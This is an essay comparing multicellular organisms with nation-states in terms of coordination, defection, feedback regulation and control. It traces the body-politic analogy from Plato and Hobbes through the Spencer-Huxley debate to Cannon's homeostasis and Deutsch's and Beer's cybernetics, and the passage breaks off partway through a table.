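# Multicellular organisms and nation-states compared: coordination, defection and control

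## What is being compared

A multicellular organism is a body made of many cells, in animals usually descended from one fertilised egg. A nation-state is a political body that claims the sole right to use legitimate force over a territory and a people. Political writers have described states as bodies since antiquity, and biologists have described bodies as states of cells since the nineteenth century. Animals and states are both large collectives that act in many respects as one thing, and both rely on parts that might do better, at least for a while, by taking from the collective and giving nothing back.

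### A multicellular animal

An animal begins as a single cell, the fertilised egg, which divides repeatedly until the body holds billions or trillions of cells. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so nearly every cell that has a nucleus (the compartment that holds almost all of the DNA) carries the same genes, apart from copying errors that build up over a lifetime. Cells differ because each kind uses a different selection of those genes. A muscle cell makes proteins that let it contract, while a cell in the lining of the gut makes proteins that let it absorb food. Cells that work together form tissues, and tissues form organs.

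*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) compiles estimates for some 400 cell types in 60 tissues of the human body. A 70 kg reference man has about 36 trillion cells, and a 60 kg reference woman has about 28 trillion. Some 29 trillion of the man's cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and therefore cannot divide. Skeletal muscle cells make up less than 0.002% of the cells with a nucleus but about half of the body's 45 kg of cell mass. These figures are rough, since two studies of the same cell type commonly differ by a factor of two to four, but they indicate how many cells a body has and how different those cells can be.

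The division between germline and body cells matters more than any difference between tissues. The germline consists of the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and so to the next generation. All other cells, including those in skin, liver, bone and brain, are body cells, or somatic cells. However often a liver cell divides, its descendants normally die with the animal. Its genes can reach the next generation only as copies that eggs or sperm carry. The division is less strict in some multicellular organisms. Many plants, according to Oxford University Press's *Organisms as societies*, can grow a new individual from a multicellular offshoot, which is one reason to use an animal rather than an oak as the standard case.

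### A nation-state

A state's boundaries are set by law and recognition rather than by a physical surface such as skin. The state is usually defined, following a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. The word "legitimate" excludes robbers, who use force but whom few people think have a right to it. The monopoly is compatible with self-defence because citizens may use force only as far as the law allows. "Successfully" excludes a government in exile that claims the monopoly but cannot enforce it.

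The "nation" in nation-state is the people who regard themselves as belonging together through language, history or shared citizenship. Nations and states seldom match exactly, because many states contain several peoples and many peoples are spread across state borders.

A state works through law, taxation and officials, which depend on one another. Law sets general rules and says who may enforce them. Taxes are compulsory and fund the courts, the army, the roads and the schools. Officials collect the taxes and apply the law. Their powers belong to the post and normally pass to a successor when they leave. Officials also have private lives outside their work for the state, as do citizens in general, who can emigrate, hold a second passport or give their first loyalty to a church.

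### Complex systems, coordination and control

Animals and states are both complex systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts taken singly. This definition follows the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who stressed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that the difficulty is practical. Nothing mysterious is added when the parts combine, but even someone who knows the parts and the laws by which they interact will find it hard to work out what the whole will do. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of related ideas across the sciences, shows that researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity. Different authors tie the word to different properties, so calling a state more or less complex than a body means little without naming the measure.

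Simon also observed that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs; families make up villages or tribes, and these make up larger groupings. He called any such arrangement a hierarchy, whether or not it has a boss. Biologists can usually see the parts because they sit in different places, but social scientists have to ask who deals with whom, since two people in constant contact may live a thousand miles apart. Simon thought that intensity of interaction could be used to identify the parts in both kinds of system, and noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions at a distance.

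Coordination means that the parts of a system fit their actions together, whether or not anyone commands them to. Musicians in an orchestra coordinate by watching a conductor. Drivers who meet on a narrow road coordinate by each keeping to the same side, even when no police officer is present. Control is the ability to keep a system's behaviour within chosen or evolved limits. In a mammal, evolved mechanisms hold body temperature within a narrow range; in a state, a legislature may choose a ceiling for public debt and try to keep to it. A system can have a great deal of coordination and very little control, as when sailors carry out a well-planned mutiny and the captain loses control of the ship.

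### Defection and the prisoner's dilemma

Defection means taking the benefits of a cooperative group while withholding one's own contribution or breaking the group's rules. Biologists usually call it cheating, and cancer is its best-known form inside a body. The standard way to show why defection tempts is a small game, the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess, and neither prisoner knows what the other will do. Stripped of the story, each of two players either cooperates or defects, and receives a payoff that depends on both moves:

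| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| **You defect** | You get 5 | You get 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for you in both cases. The same is true for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. The pair's total is highest when both cooperate (6), lower when only one does (5), and lowest when neither does (2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out a common view that the game shows a conflict between what is rational for an individual and what is rational for a group.

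The players can also be two neighbouring cells that live on food they must digest outside their own walls. A cell cooperates by releasing a digestive enzyme, which takes energy and material to make. It defects by releasing none and absorbing whatever its neighbour's enzyme sets free. Payoffs are measured in extra descendants, and natural selection takes the place of reasoning. If cells pair up at random, a line that has lost the enzyme leaves more descendants than a line that still makes it, whichever kind of neighbour it meets. Non-producers therefore spread, and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. This result depends on random pairing, which does not hold for the cells of a single animal.

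The game may not apply to cells within a body at all. In *The 'Cell State' Revived?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the worry that such cells cannot really trade payoffs, because signals from other cells largely determine what they do. He is not persuaded, since humans and workers in an insect colony also depend on their societies and respond to signals from others. His reply seems right, but the payoffs still need careful interpretation. A liver cell normally has no descendants after the animal dies, so a "gain" for it can only mean more copies of itself during the animal's life.

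The same table can describe two taxpayers whose taxes fund a flood wall. If both pay, the wall is built and each gains 3. If only one pays, the evader keeps the money and still gets some protection, for a payoff of 5, while the other bears the whole cost and ends with 0. If both evade, each keeps the money but remains exposed to flooding, for a payoff of 1. Unlike the cells, the taxpayers can foresee these outcomes. They can also talk, make promises, resent being cheated and agree to appoint a tax inspector.

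The inspector is an example of enforcement, which biologists call policing. Enforcement is action that prevents defection, removes defectors or makes defection unprofitable. If the inspector catches every evader, any fine above 2 makes paying the better choice, whatever the neighbour does. If the inspector catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same effect on someone who goes by the average result. Real states have millions of taxpayers, but the temptation to evade is no smaller, because when a million others have paid, the wall stands whether or not one more person pays.

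### From Plato to the cell

Plato compared a city to a person. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), the good city has rulers, soldiers, and a class of farmers and craftsmen, who correspond to reason, spirit and appetite in the soul. The best-governed city is also the one most like a single person, who feels the pain as a whole when a finger is hurt.

The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), gives the image a more practical use. Rome's common people, the plebs, had walked out of the city, and the senate sent Menenius Agrippa to persuade them to come back. He told them a fable in which the other parts of the body were angry that the belly did nothing but enjoy what they brought it, so they resolved to starve it. They wasted away themselves, and so learned that the belly had been feeding them in return. The fable persuaded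 the plebs, but they also won a concrete concession, magistrates of their own called tribunes, whom nobody was allowed to harm.

In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651, reprinted by Standard Ebooks), Thomas Hobbes treats the body as a machine and describes the state as an "artificial man" that people make by covenant. He compares sovereignty to its soul, magistrates to its joints, reward and punishment to its nerves, sedition to sickness, and civil war to death.

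All three authors used a person or a body to explain a political community. Biologists could make the reverse comparison only once they knew what bodies were made of. Robert Hooke named cells in 1665, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology*, Matthias Schleiden in 1838 and Theodor Schwann in 1839 advanced the theory that cells are the basic living units. Within a generation, the pathologist Rudolf Virchow called the organism a "cell state", and the philosopher Herbert Spencer called society an organism.

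### Three different claims

People who compare bodies with states make different kinds of claims, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

The weakest claim is that the comparison is an illustration. It helps someone notice or remember a feature of states, which then has to be established by looking at states themselves. Plato's main argument, which compares a city to a person, needs no more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that the analogy does its job if it merely suggests an account of justice in a person that can then stand by itself. But Plato's Socrates sometimes treats the analogy as strong enough to deduce what a person must be like from what a city is like.

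A bolder claim is that the same causal mechanism operates in bodies and states. Simon's parable of two watchmakers illustrates this kind of claim. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both are repeatedly interrupted by the telephone. One builds in stable blocks of ten parts and loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to start again. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred as each part is added, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. The argument does not depend on what the parts are, so it might bear on both tissues and provinces, although Simon spoke of "relevance" and thought "application" too strong a word. The prisoner's dilemma is another possible shared mechanism. *Organisms as societies* calls the cell state "more than a metaphor" on similar grounds, because the theory of social evolution,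 which biologists also apply to insect colonies, helps to explain how multicellular bodies arose. But that claim is about cells and animal societies, and extending it to states requires evidence about states.

The strongest claim is that a state literally is an organism. A shared mechanism would not establish this, since aeroplanes and birds both get lift from their wings, yet an aeroplane is not a bird. A state would have to meet a definition of "organism", and biologists have not agreed on one. Birch reports that the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a unit with high cooperation and low conflict among its parts, and a state could at least be assessed by that definition. He suggests that a physiologist or an immunologist would probably define it differently.

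## What a comparison of body and state can prove

An illustration only needs to help the reader understand an idea, but drawing a conclusion about states from facts about bodies requires an argument from analogy. Such arguments vary a great deal in strength. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and his friend, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, agreed on most of the likenesses between a society and an animal, but argued in print about what those likenesses implied for government.

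### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out argument by analogy in three steps. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might have life. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Earth supports life, so perhaps they do too. The similarities don't make such a conclusion certain. They may give it some support, or may only give people a reason to investigate.

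The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy in a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Each row pairs similar features, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Hesse also considered how the features within each column are related, and Reid's argument for life on other planets is weak on this point. None of the features he lists explains why the Earth has life, so they give little reason to expect life on other planets that share them.

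Likenesses without such an explanation are easy to find. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows, "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should infer that lines of equal length do too. The philosopher John Norton calls an argument that requires only shared properties a "bare analogy", and notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that people have long recognised that it permits too many inferences.

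Hesse therefore added three conditions. In the source, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer in the target. There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. On her account, the comparison of heat to a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

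Her demand for a cause is too strict for some subjects. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, which points did attract. He knew of no cause that linked those properties to attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed a looser rule, under which the connection in the source may be causal, statistical or mathematical, as long as it is explicit and no critical difference stops it from holding in the target. For bodies and states, requiring a causal connection still seems right, because people who compare them usually want to know what would happen if a government did more or less, and they cannot run an experiment to find out, as Franklin proposed to do.

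Even a relevant similarity can count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is very cold today, like Antarctica, and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Counting similarities would therefore favor present-day Mars, but early Mars is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life.

### Spencer's social organism

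Spencer began *The Social Organism* (1860) with his conclusion, that societies grow and are not made. No ruler commanded Lancashire to spin cotton or Sheffield to make cutlery. People pursued their own welfare, and the division of labour spread so gradually that hardly anyone noticed until modern times. Spencer thought even laws grew this way, because they last only if they suit the character of the people. Cromwell tried to impose a new social order on England, but the old institutions revived soon after his death.

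Spencer accordingly faulted both Plato and Hobbes for treating society as something that people put together, like a watch. He also saw no warrant for comparing it with a human being in particular. His own comparison was with living bodies in general, and he found four likenesses:

1. Societies and organisms start small and grow, some of them to ten thousand times their original size.
2. They start with almost no structure and become steadily more complex.
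3. Their parts hardly depend on each other at first, but come to depend on each other so much that none can live without the rest.
4. The whole outlives its parts, which are born, work and die while it continues.

Living bodies share these features, and he claimed that nothing else has them except societies. He then listed four differences between bodies and societies and tried to minimize each one.

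| Difference | Spencer's reply |
|---|---|
| A society has no definite outward shape. | Many plants and some lower animals have none either. |
| Citizens live scattered over a territory, while the tissue of an animal is continuous. | Some simple organisms consist of cells scattered through a jelly, and the land between citizens is full of the plants and animals that feed them. |
| Citizens move about, while most cells stay in place. | People do their work in fixed places, and others take over when they leave. |
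| All citizens can feel, while in an animal only one special tissue can. | In animals without nerves, all parts share whatever feeling there is, but the contrast remains "tolerably decided". |

Spencer regarded the difference in feeling as perhaps the most important, because it meant that society has no shared consciousness whose welfare could outweigh that of the citizens. He thought the other three differences were minor, but he drew on different organisms to answer them. He cited plants to answer the lack of a definite shape, and cells held in jelly to answer the scattering of citizens. For government he turned to animals with backbones, and compared Parliament with the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. He wrote that the cerebrum averages the interests of a life and Parliament averages the interests of the classes. No single organism has all the features that he matched with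 English society, and someone who can choose a new organism for each feature can match almost anything.

Spencer's parallels are often ingenious. Traders carry goods between producers and consumers as blood vessels carry food between tissues. Railways have double tracks for traffic in opposite directions, as the body has arteries and veins, and telegraph wires run beside the tracks as nerves run beside arteries. These parallels fill in the rows of Hesse's table but add little to the columns. They would support Spencer's conclusion only if something about growing larger, more complex and more interdependent, and outliving one's parts, implied that nobody is in charge of the process.

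An institution can grow like an organism and still be deliberately planned. A state post office starts with a few routes, adds sorting offices and grades of staff that depend on each other, and outlives every postman, yet officials plan much of what it does. In a later essay, reprinted in an enlarged edition of *The Man Versus the State*, Spencer conceded that the British Post Office worked well. He credited its best reforms to outsiders such as Rowland Hill, who had to push them through against the wishes of its employees. But those reforms were still deliberate, because outsiders devised them and the government carried them out.

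Spencer's good evidence for unplanned growth comes from Lancashire and Sheffield, and it does not depend on comparing a society with an animal. It supports the claim that some very complex arrangements arise without a planner. He also extends the claim to laws, but his argument there is much weaker. It is hard to see what could count against him if a law that lasts must have grown out of the national character and a law that fails proves that rulers cannot make societies.

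### Huxley turns the comparison round

Some opponents of England's Education Act of 1870, which set up public elementary schools, held that the state should do no more than the work of a policeman. Huxley's *Administrative Nihilism* (1871) is a reply to them, and to Spencer as the most consistent of them. Huxley quoted Spencer's passage on Parliament and the brain and called it "very just", but argued that a body run on Spencer's political principles would not last long. Each muscle would deny the nervous system any right to interfere with it, except to stop it from hindering another muscle, and each gland would claim the right to secrete as it pleased. In fact, Huxley wrote, the brain thinks and acts for the whole organism and rules its components "with a rod of iron". If the comparison proved anything, it supported far more government than existed, and more than Huxley himself wanted.

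Huxley kept Spencer's four likenesses between body and state but argued from a different feature of the body. Spencer had relied on the fact that a body forms without a designer, while Huxley relied on the fact that, once formed, it has a centre that commands the muscles. Both features are real, and the four likenesses give no reason to extend one to the state but not the other.

Huxley saw this and based his case for public schools and sanitary laws on the effects neighbours have on each other, rather than on the comparison. He argued that a man whose foul drains give the family next door typhoid restricts their freedom as much as if he went about with a pistol, and that children who grow up unable to earn a living add to everyone's taxes. He thought people should decide case by case how far the state should go.

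Huxley also saw a profound difference in that societies rest on a contract, spoken or unspoken, in which each member gives up some freedom in return for the advantages of association. No higher animal, he argued, forms by the union of creatures that once lived independently. He therefore thought a society was more like a molecule, whose atoms keep their own powers while the compound restrains them. His point about origins is sound as far as it goes, since an animal grows from one egg. His point about consent is weaker, because he counted a slave's labour, and even handing over a purse at pistol point, as the performance of a contract. If submitting to force counts as agreement, muscles could equally be said to agree to obey the brain. The molecule is also only an analogy. Atoms don't give up freedom, and a chemist's compounds have a maker, whereas Spencer denied that societies have one.

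### Two nervous systems

Spencer answered the next month in "Specialized Administration", which *The Man Versus the State* reprints. His reply distinguishes outer organs from inner ones. Limbs and senses deal with a world that changes from moment to moment, so they need to respond at once to a central command. The stomach, gut and heart do much the same work whatever is happening outside, and a largely separate set of nerves regulates them. He argued that a society has the same division. In his view, armies and navies must be under despotic control, while farms, mills and shops adjust to each other through orders, prices and market reports, without instructions from the Home Office.

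Spencer combined this with a distinction between positive regulation, which stimulates and directs, and negative regulation, which only restrains. The outer organs need both kinds from the centre, but the inner organs need only restraint. For industry, that meant a state that prevents aggression and enforces contracts. A working organ must receive blood in return or it will waste away, just as a town that sends out goods must receive what its buyers promised. Spencer wanted the state to enforce these protections far more vigorously than it did, so he objected to the label "nihilism". He pointed out that nobody would call the Ten Commandments nihilistic, though eight of them are prohibitions.

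Much of Spencer's physiology was good. Digestion and circulation continue in sleep. The gut goes on contracting after its nerves have been cut, and the heart of a cold-blooded animal beats for some time outside the body. Where something obstructs the gut, the muscle behind the obstruction thickens without a signal from the brain. Zoologists of the day believed that some marine relatives of the jellyfish had many different organs and no nervous system. Huxley replied that recent research had shown more and more influence of the brain and spinal cord over the internal organs. Spencer accepted this, but answered that the organs could carry on when sleep or an anaesthetic had largely suspended that influence.

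Spencer's reply answers the charge of self-contradiction. Huxley's "rod of iron" describes the control of muscles fairly well but that of the gut rather badly, so a person can compare society with an animal and still believe that trade mostly runs itself. The reply still fails as a case for a minimal state, for reasons found in Spencer's own account.

An organ that the brain does not control may still be controlled by other nerves. Spencer wrote that local nerve centres "excite" the internal organs into cooperating, which is positive regulation by his own definition. He compared these centres to the market, but a socialist could compare them to a ministry of industry, and the anatomy gives no reason to prefer either comparison. The comparison of blood with wages has a similar flaw. Spencer reported that nerve fibres accompany the arteries and narrow them, so nerves help to determine how much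 blood an organ receives. An organ also has no contract for its blood supply and no court in which to enforce one.

Spencer also oddly left the lungs out of his claim about the inner organs, "omitting the respiratory" parts on the ground that a society has nothing like them. But breathing is an internal process that life depends on from minute to minute, and in mammals it stops without signals from the brainstem. Spencer therefore excluded the best example for Huxley's side before testing his claim. His social parallel to sleep also has a gap. He observed that Liverpool imports and Manchester manufactures while ministers are away shooting grouse. But the courts and police keep working during a parliamentary recess, and existing laws stay in force, so the example shows only that trade can do without new laws for a few months.

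The philosopher Eric Mack, in his foreword to *The Man Versus the State*, calls Spencer's reply "both implausible and doctrinally corrosive". He argues that it is implausible because an animal's inner parts do not live under anything like a rule of equal freedom and enforced contracts. It corrodes Spencer's doctrine because it gives the state a positive role in foreign affairs, although Spencer opposed offensive war, colonies and government control of foreign trade. Mack suggests that Spencer confused this concession with the truism that a government must control its own apparatus, at home as well as abroad.

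Most of "Specialized Administration" is about human societies rather than animals. Spencer pointed out that private trade fed London every day without a plan. A merchant, Hugh Myddelton, brought water to the city in 1613, while Berlin had to wait for an English company, formed in 1845, to supply its water. France had state schools for engineers, but the railways began in England, which had none until shortly before Spencer wrote. These examples are the right kind of evidence because they concern what governments and private citizens actually did. But Spencer chose these few cases himself, and England and Prussia differed in much besides their reliance on the state.

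### Politics read into the body

The historian James Elwick argues in *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* (2003) that Spencer and Huxley started from different biologies, though many later critics thought Huxley had simply caught Spencer in a contradiction. In the 1840s and 1850s Spencer had learned about invertebrates that looked like assemblies of half-independent creatures. A centipede has a ganglion, or small nerve centre, in each segment, and some sea squirts live joined in colonies. Huxley studied the same kinds of animal and denied that compound organisms were possible. Huxley's view prevailed, and commentators then judged Spencer by Huxley's definition of an organism, unaware of his reasons for it.

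This makes Spencer more coherent than his critics allowed, although *The Social Organism* gave Huxley ample material for criticism. In it, Spencer described how the front ganglia of more developed segmented animals merge into one mass that coordinates all movement and leaves the segments little independence. He compared this with barons gradually becoming the agents of a king. His description makes centralisation a mark of development in both animals and kingdoms, which fits poorly with his opposition to central government.

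Elwick also traces where each man's picture of the body came from. Spencer grew up among religious Dissenters who resisted priests and among radicals who resisted the aristocracy, and he wrote of "republics of emotions" within an animal. Huxley used more authoritarian images, and wanted public money and authority for scientists. If Elwick is right, both men described the body in political terms before they drew any politics from it. Using such a description to support a political view is circular, because the view is already built into the description.

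German biologists divided in a similar way. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow located life and disease in individual cells, each with its own activity, and thought of the body as a society whose members are relatively independent but need each other. This society was not strictly egalitarian, since his 1859 essay, quoted in Oxford University Press's article, gives the cell state "high officials and underlings, servants and masters". The zoologist Ernst Haeckel made rank central. He described plants as republics of cells and the higher animals as monarchies ruled by the nervous system, and he held that tissues, like the classes and professions of a civilised country, become more interdependent and centralised as they advance. Virchow was a liberal member of parliament who opposed Bismarck, while Haeckel admired him. This does not prove that politics determined their biology, but cell theory alone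 cannot explain why they saw different constitutions in the body, since both accepted that animals and plants consist of cells.

The comparison had some authority in public life as well. *Theories of the Cell State in Imperial Germany* (2009) describes how professors of anatomy taught that an organism was a "social arrangement of parts" and used the idea to explain their research findings. They also drew on biology for their opinions on national questions. This put them in a strong position because few laymen could dispute the anatomy, although the weak part of the argument was the step from anatomy to the nation.

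### Naming the mechanism

Spencer used the structural likeness between bodies and states to argue for a minimal state, but Huxley thought the same likeness supported a very powerful one. An inference from bodies to states can be tested when its author names a mechanism, shows that it operates in the body, and then looks for it in the state. Both sides of the Victorian dispute made an argument that can be restated in this form.

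Huxley's comparison concerns muscles, which need a common centre because threats arrive without warning and the limbs are useless unless they move together. An army under surprise attack also needs rapid joint action, as Spencer agreed, and a town in the first days of an epidemic may need it too. Schools rarely, if ever, do, since little depends on whether all the teachers in a country change their lessons within the hour. Central control of schools may be a good idea, but the comparison with muscles doesn't support it.

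In Spencer's comparison, a part of the body that does more work receives more blood and therefore grows, so capacity follows need without a planner. Trades can behave this way. When buyers want more pottery, they pay more for it, and the potteries take on workers. But workers go, in Spencer's words, where the need is "ready to pay the most", whereas an organ needs no money to draw blood. A poor family may therefore badly need a school and still attract no teacher. Spencer answered that charity had already taught most of the poor to read. The comparison with the body cannot show whether charitable schools reached enough children in England in 1870, which had to be found out by counting the pupils.

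## Coordination with and without a centre

A body coordinates its cells in several ways at once, so it has both Huxley's ruling brain and Spencer's self-governing organs. Twentieth-century physiologists discovered the mechanisms behind many of these arrangements, and engineers and political scientists then looked for similar ones in governments and economies.

### How the body regulates blood sugar

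In negative feedback, a departure from some level triggers a change that reduces the departure. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich trace the principle to a water clock that Ktesibios designed in Alexandria in the second century BCE. When the water level fell, a float sank and opened a valve. The rising water then lifted the float and closed the valve.

The control of blood sugar is a good example from the body. An adult's five litres or so of blood normally contain about five grams of glucose, the sugar that cells burn for energy, and a single meal can bring in ten times as much. The concentration stays fairly steady because of the following loop:

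1. Glucose passes from the gut into the blood, and its concentration rises.
2. Beta cells, which sit in small clusters in the pancreas called islets, absorb and burn more glucose as the concentration rises. This makes them release insulin, a hormone (a chemical signal that travels in the blood).
3. Insulin causes muscle and fat cells to take in glucose. It also causes liver cells to store glucose as glycogen, a compact reserve, and to release less of it.
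4. The concentration falls, so the beta cells burn less glucose and release less insulin.
5. If the concentration falls too far, neighbouring alpha cells release another hormone, glucagon, and liver cells turn glycogen back into glucose.

Physiologists describe such loops in terms of sensors, which detect a change, and effectors, which act on it. *Stratodynamics* (2026) lists the pancreatic islets alongside the sensors that regulate blood pressure and the circuits that regulate body temperature. In the glucose loop, the islet cells are the sensors, and the liver, muscle and fat cells are the main effectors. This loop can run without signals from the brain.

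The Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for this kind of stability in 1926. He put the ordinary range of blood glucose at 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms appear only when glucose falls to about 45, and above 180 the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Cannon chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the level varies. His book *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) defines homeostasis as a condition "which may vary, but which is relatively constant".

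A thermostat's dial sets a target temperature, called the setpoint. Physiologists have not found an equivalent for body temperature, though many assumed the body must have one. Bechtel and Bich report the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky's view that several independent loops, each controlling a different response, together produce a balance. If he is right, the body can keep a steady temperature without any part of it storing the correct one. Similarly, a stable price in a society does not show that anybody set it.

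### Regulation away from the brain

Much of the body's regulation is more local still. When a muscle works hard, its waste products widen the small blood vessels nearby and bring it more blood. A cut vessel narrows, and platelets stick to the damaged wall. Many of the signals that guide immune cells also come from the tissue around them. Cannon's *La sagesse du corps* (2024), a French edition of his 1932 book, gives further examples. Muscle fibres take turns during a long effort, and the kidney's filters work intermittently. Even the heart, at 70 beats a minute, rests between beats for a total of about fifteen hours a day.

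The brain can still override a local loop. Cannon found that three to ten minutes of excitement raised a cat's blood sugar by 34% on average. Excitement produced no consistent rise in cats without sympathetic nerves, which carry emergency signals to the organs. These nerves raise blood sugar before the muscles have used any of it, whereas the islet cells can respond only once a change has reached them.

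Coordination "without a centre" can therefore mean several things. No cell directs the others when a muscle's blood vessels widen. The pancreas is a centre for blood glucose and digestive juices but does not control breathing. The brainstem controls breathing without conscious thought, and the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, directs deliberate movement. An animal has many centres with narrow tasks, and even the brain does not control most of the body's chemistry.

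This local freedom depends on a fluid that all the cells share. A cell deep in the liver cannot search for food or get rid of its own waste, so it relies on blood and lymph, which Cannon called the "fluid matrix". As long as certain organs keep this fluid steady, the others need far fewer controls of their own. Cannon added that the organs controlling the fluid also live in it, so they protect themselves when they protect the rest.

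### Cannon's lesson for society

Cannon thought that animals' ways of staying stable might suggest general principles for other organisations, "even social and industrial". He developed the idea in an epilogue to his book, written during the Great Depression. A mechanic in a city is too specialised to grow food or make clothes and, like a cell in an organ, depends on deliveries. Cannon therefore compared the body's fluid matrix with canals, roads and railways, and the vehicles and merchants that use them. He included money and credit, because people can take goods from the stream only if they put something of equal value into it.

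The flow of commerce can become blocked when a new machine puts thousands out of work or frightened people hoard their money. Goods pile up, factories dismiss workers, and those workers can no longer buy what other factories make. Cannon pointed out that the workers are not to blame and cannot repair the system by themselves.

He drew several suggestions for society from physiology. Society should put stability before thrift, as the body does when it discards surplus sugar or burns fuel by shivering to protect its internal conditions. Economists should look for early warnings in the flow of trade. Society should create an authority with the power to limit production to demand, store goods for a crisis, require saving out of wages, and find work and training for the unemployed. He noted that the lower centres of the brain manage the body's reserves automatically, without the cortex.

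The authority Cannon describes in his epilogue can limit production and compel saving, which is the opposite of laissez-faire. Some later readers still took his argument for a defence of free markets, and the historians Stephen Cross and William Albury accused him of treating the economy as a self-regulating system. Pierre-Nicolas Oberhauser and Mathieu Arminjon, who edited *La sagesse du corps*, reply, consistently with the epilogue, that he regarded social homeostasis as a goal, not a fact.

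The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem had a better objection, that a society needs regulation precisely because it does not regulate itself as an organism does. Cannon had seen a rudimentary form of social homeostasis in politics, where conservative governments provoke revolt and lax ones bring in reformers. In his book, published the year before Hitler came to power, he wrote that such swings rarely end in disaster.

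Targets are also harder to set for an economy than for an animal's body. An animal inherits the mechanisms that keep its glucose within a range, and a physician can check whether that range keeps it alive, but a country has no such standard for how many shoes to produce. Cannon's authority could not treat demand as a fixed target for production, because demand depends on wages and prices, which the authority would itself affect.

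Cannon returned to the subject in his 1940 presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, published in 1941 as "The Body Physiologic and the Body Politic". *A Biocratic Paradigm* quotes his ideal of a "biocracy", a society whose members cooperate like cells in a democracy, in which "any form of dictatorship would lead to degeneration and death". The Greek physician Alcmaeon had a similar idea around 500 BC. George Billman's *Homeostasis* (2020) quotes his definition of health as equal rights among the wet, the dry, the cold and the hot, and his view that it was harmful for any one of them to rule alone.

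Physiology gives little support to the democratic half of this comparison. Liver cells do not vote on how much insulin the pancreas releases, and an overactive gland is malfunctioning rather than seizing power illegitimately. *Medicine, Religion, and the Humanitarian Ethos* reports that Cannon thought the links between science and democracy were as obvious as those between liberty and democracy. His political convictions probably shaped his account of the body, as Spencer's and Huxley's had shaped theirs.

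The sociologist Robert Merton dismissed the parallel between blood and railways as fruitless, but he had his students read Cannon's book for its method. An investigator asks what a system needs to survive, identifies the arrangements that normally meet each need, and then looks for others that take over when those fail. Applying the method to a country requires evidence about that country at every step.

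### Governments as steering systems

Cannon's ideas reached political science through engineering. In 1943 his colleague Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were working on anti-aircraft defence. They argued that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. Wiener later named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman". Bechtel and Bich argue that its founders narrowed Cannon's idea by concentrating on a single loop with a single target, whereas he had described many overlapping processes that keep a condition within a range.

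In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed that scholars pay less attention to how much force a government has and more to how well it steers. A government steers by gathering information, comparing it with its goals and correcting course. Its success depends on four quantities. Load is the amount and speed of change it faces, lag is the delay between news and response, gain is the size of the correction, and lead is how far ahead it forecasts.

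When information lags, a stronger response, or higher gain, can make control worse. Suppose a state grain reserve is 40,000 tonnes above its target. Each month officials sell whatever surplus their figures show, or buy grain to cover a shortage. With current figures, they remove the surplus in one month. Now suppose the figures are a month old. In the first month they show no surplus, so the officials do nothing. In the second they sell 40,000 tonnes and reach the target. In the third the figures still show the old surplus, so they sell another 40,000 tonnes and create a shortage. The reserve then swings between surplus and shortage indefinitely. If the officials correct only half of the reported gap each month, the swings die away.

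Deutsch's scheme also allows for power, which no gland has. He described it as the ability "to afford not to learn", since a strong government can persist in a mistake while other people suffer the consequences.

His terms are more useful for asking questions than for answering them, because the load or gain of an actual government is hard to measure. The vocabulary is also very broad. *Devolution as an Opportunity to Test the Synergism Hypothesis* finds cybernetic processes in families, football teams, armies, governments, bacterial colonies and baboon troops. If well-run and badly run governments both have feedback, its presence alone cannot explain the difference between them.

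The British management consultant Stafford Beer turned cybernetics into a design for organisations. His viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and based on the human nervous system, lists five functions that any lasting organisation needs:

| Function | What it does | Example in a state-owned industry |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Carries out the work | Factories |
| System 2 | Prevents units from disrupting one another | Shared delivery schedules |
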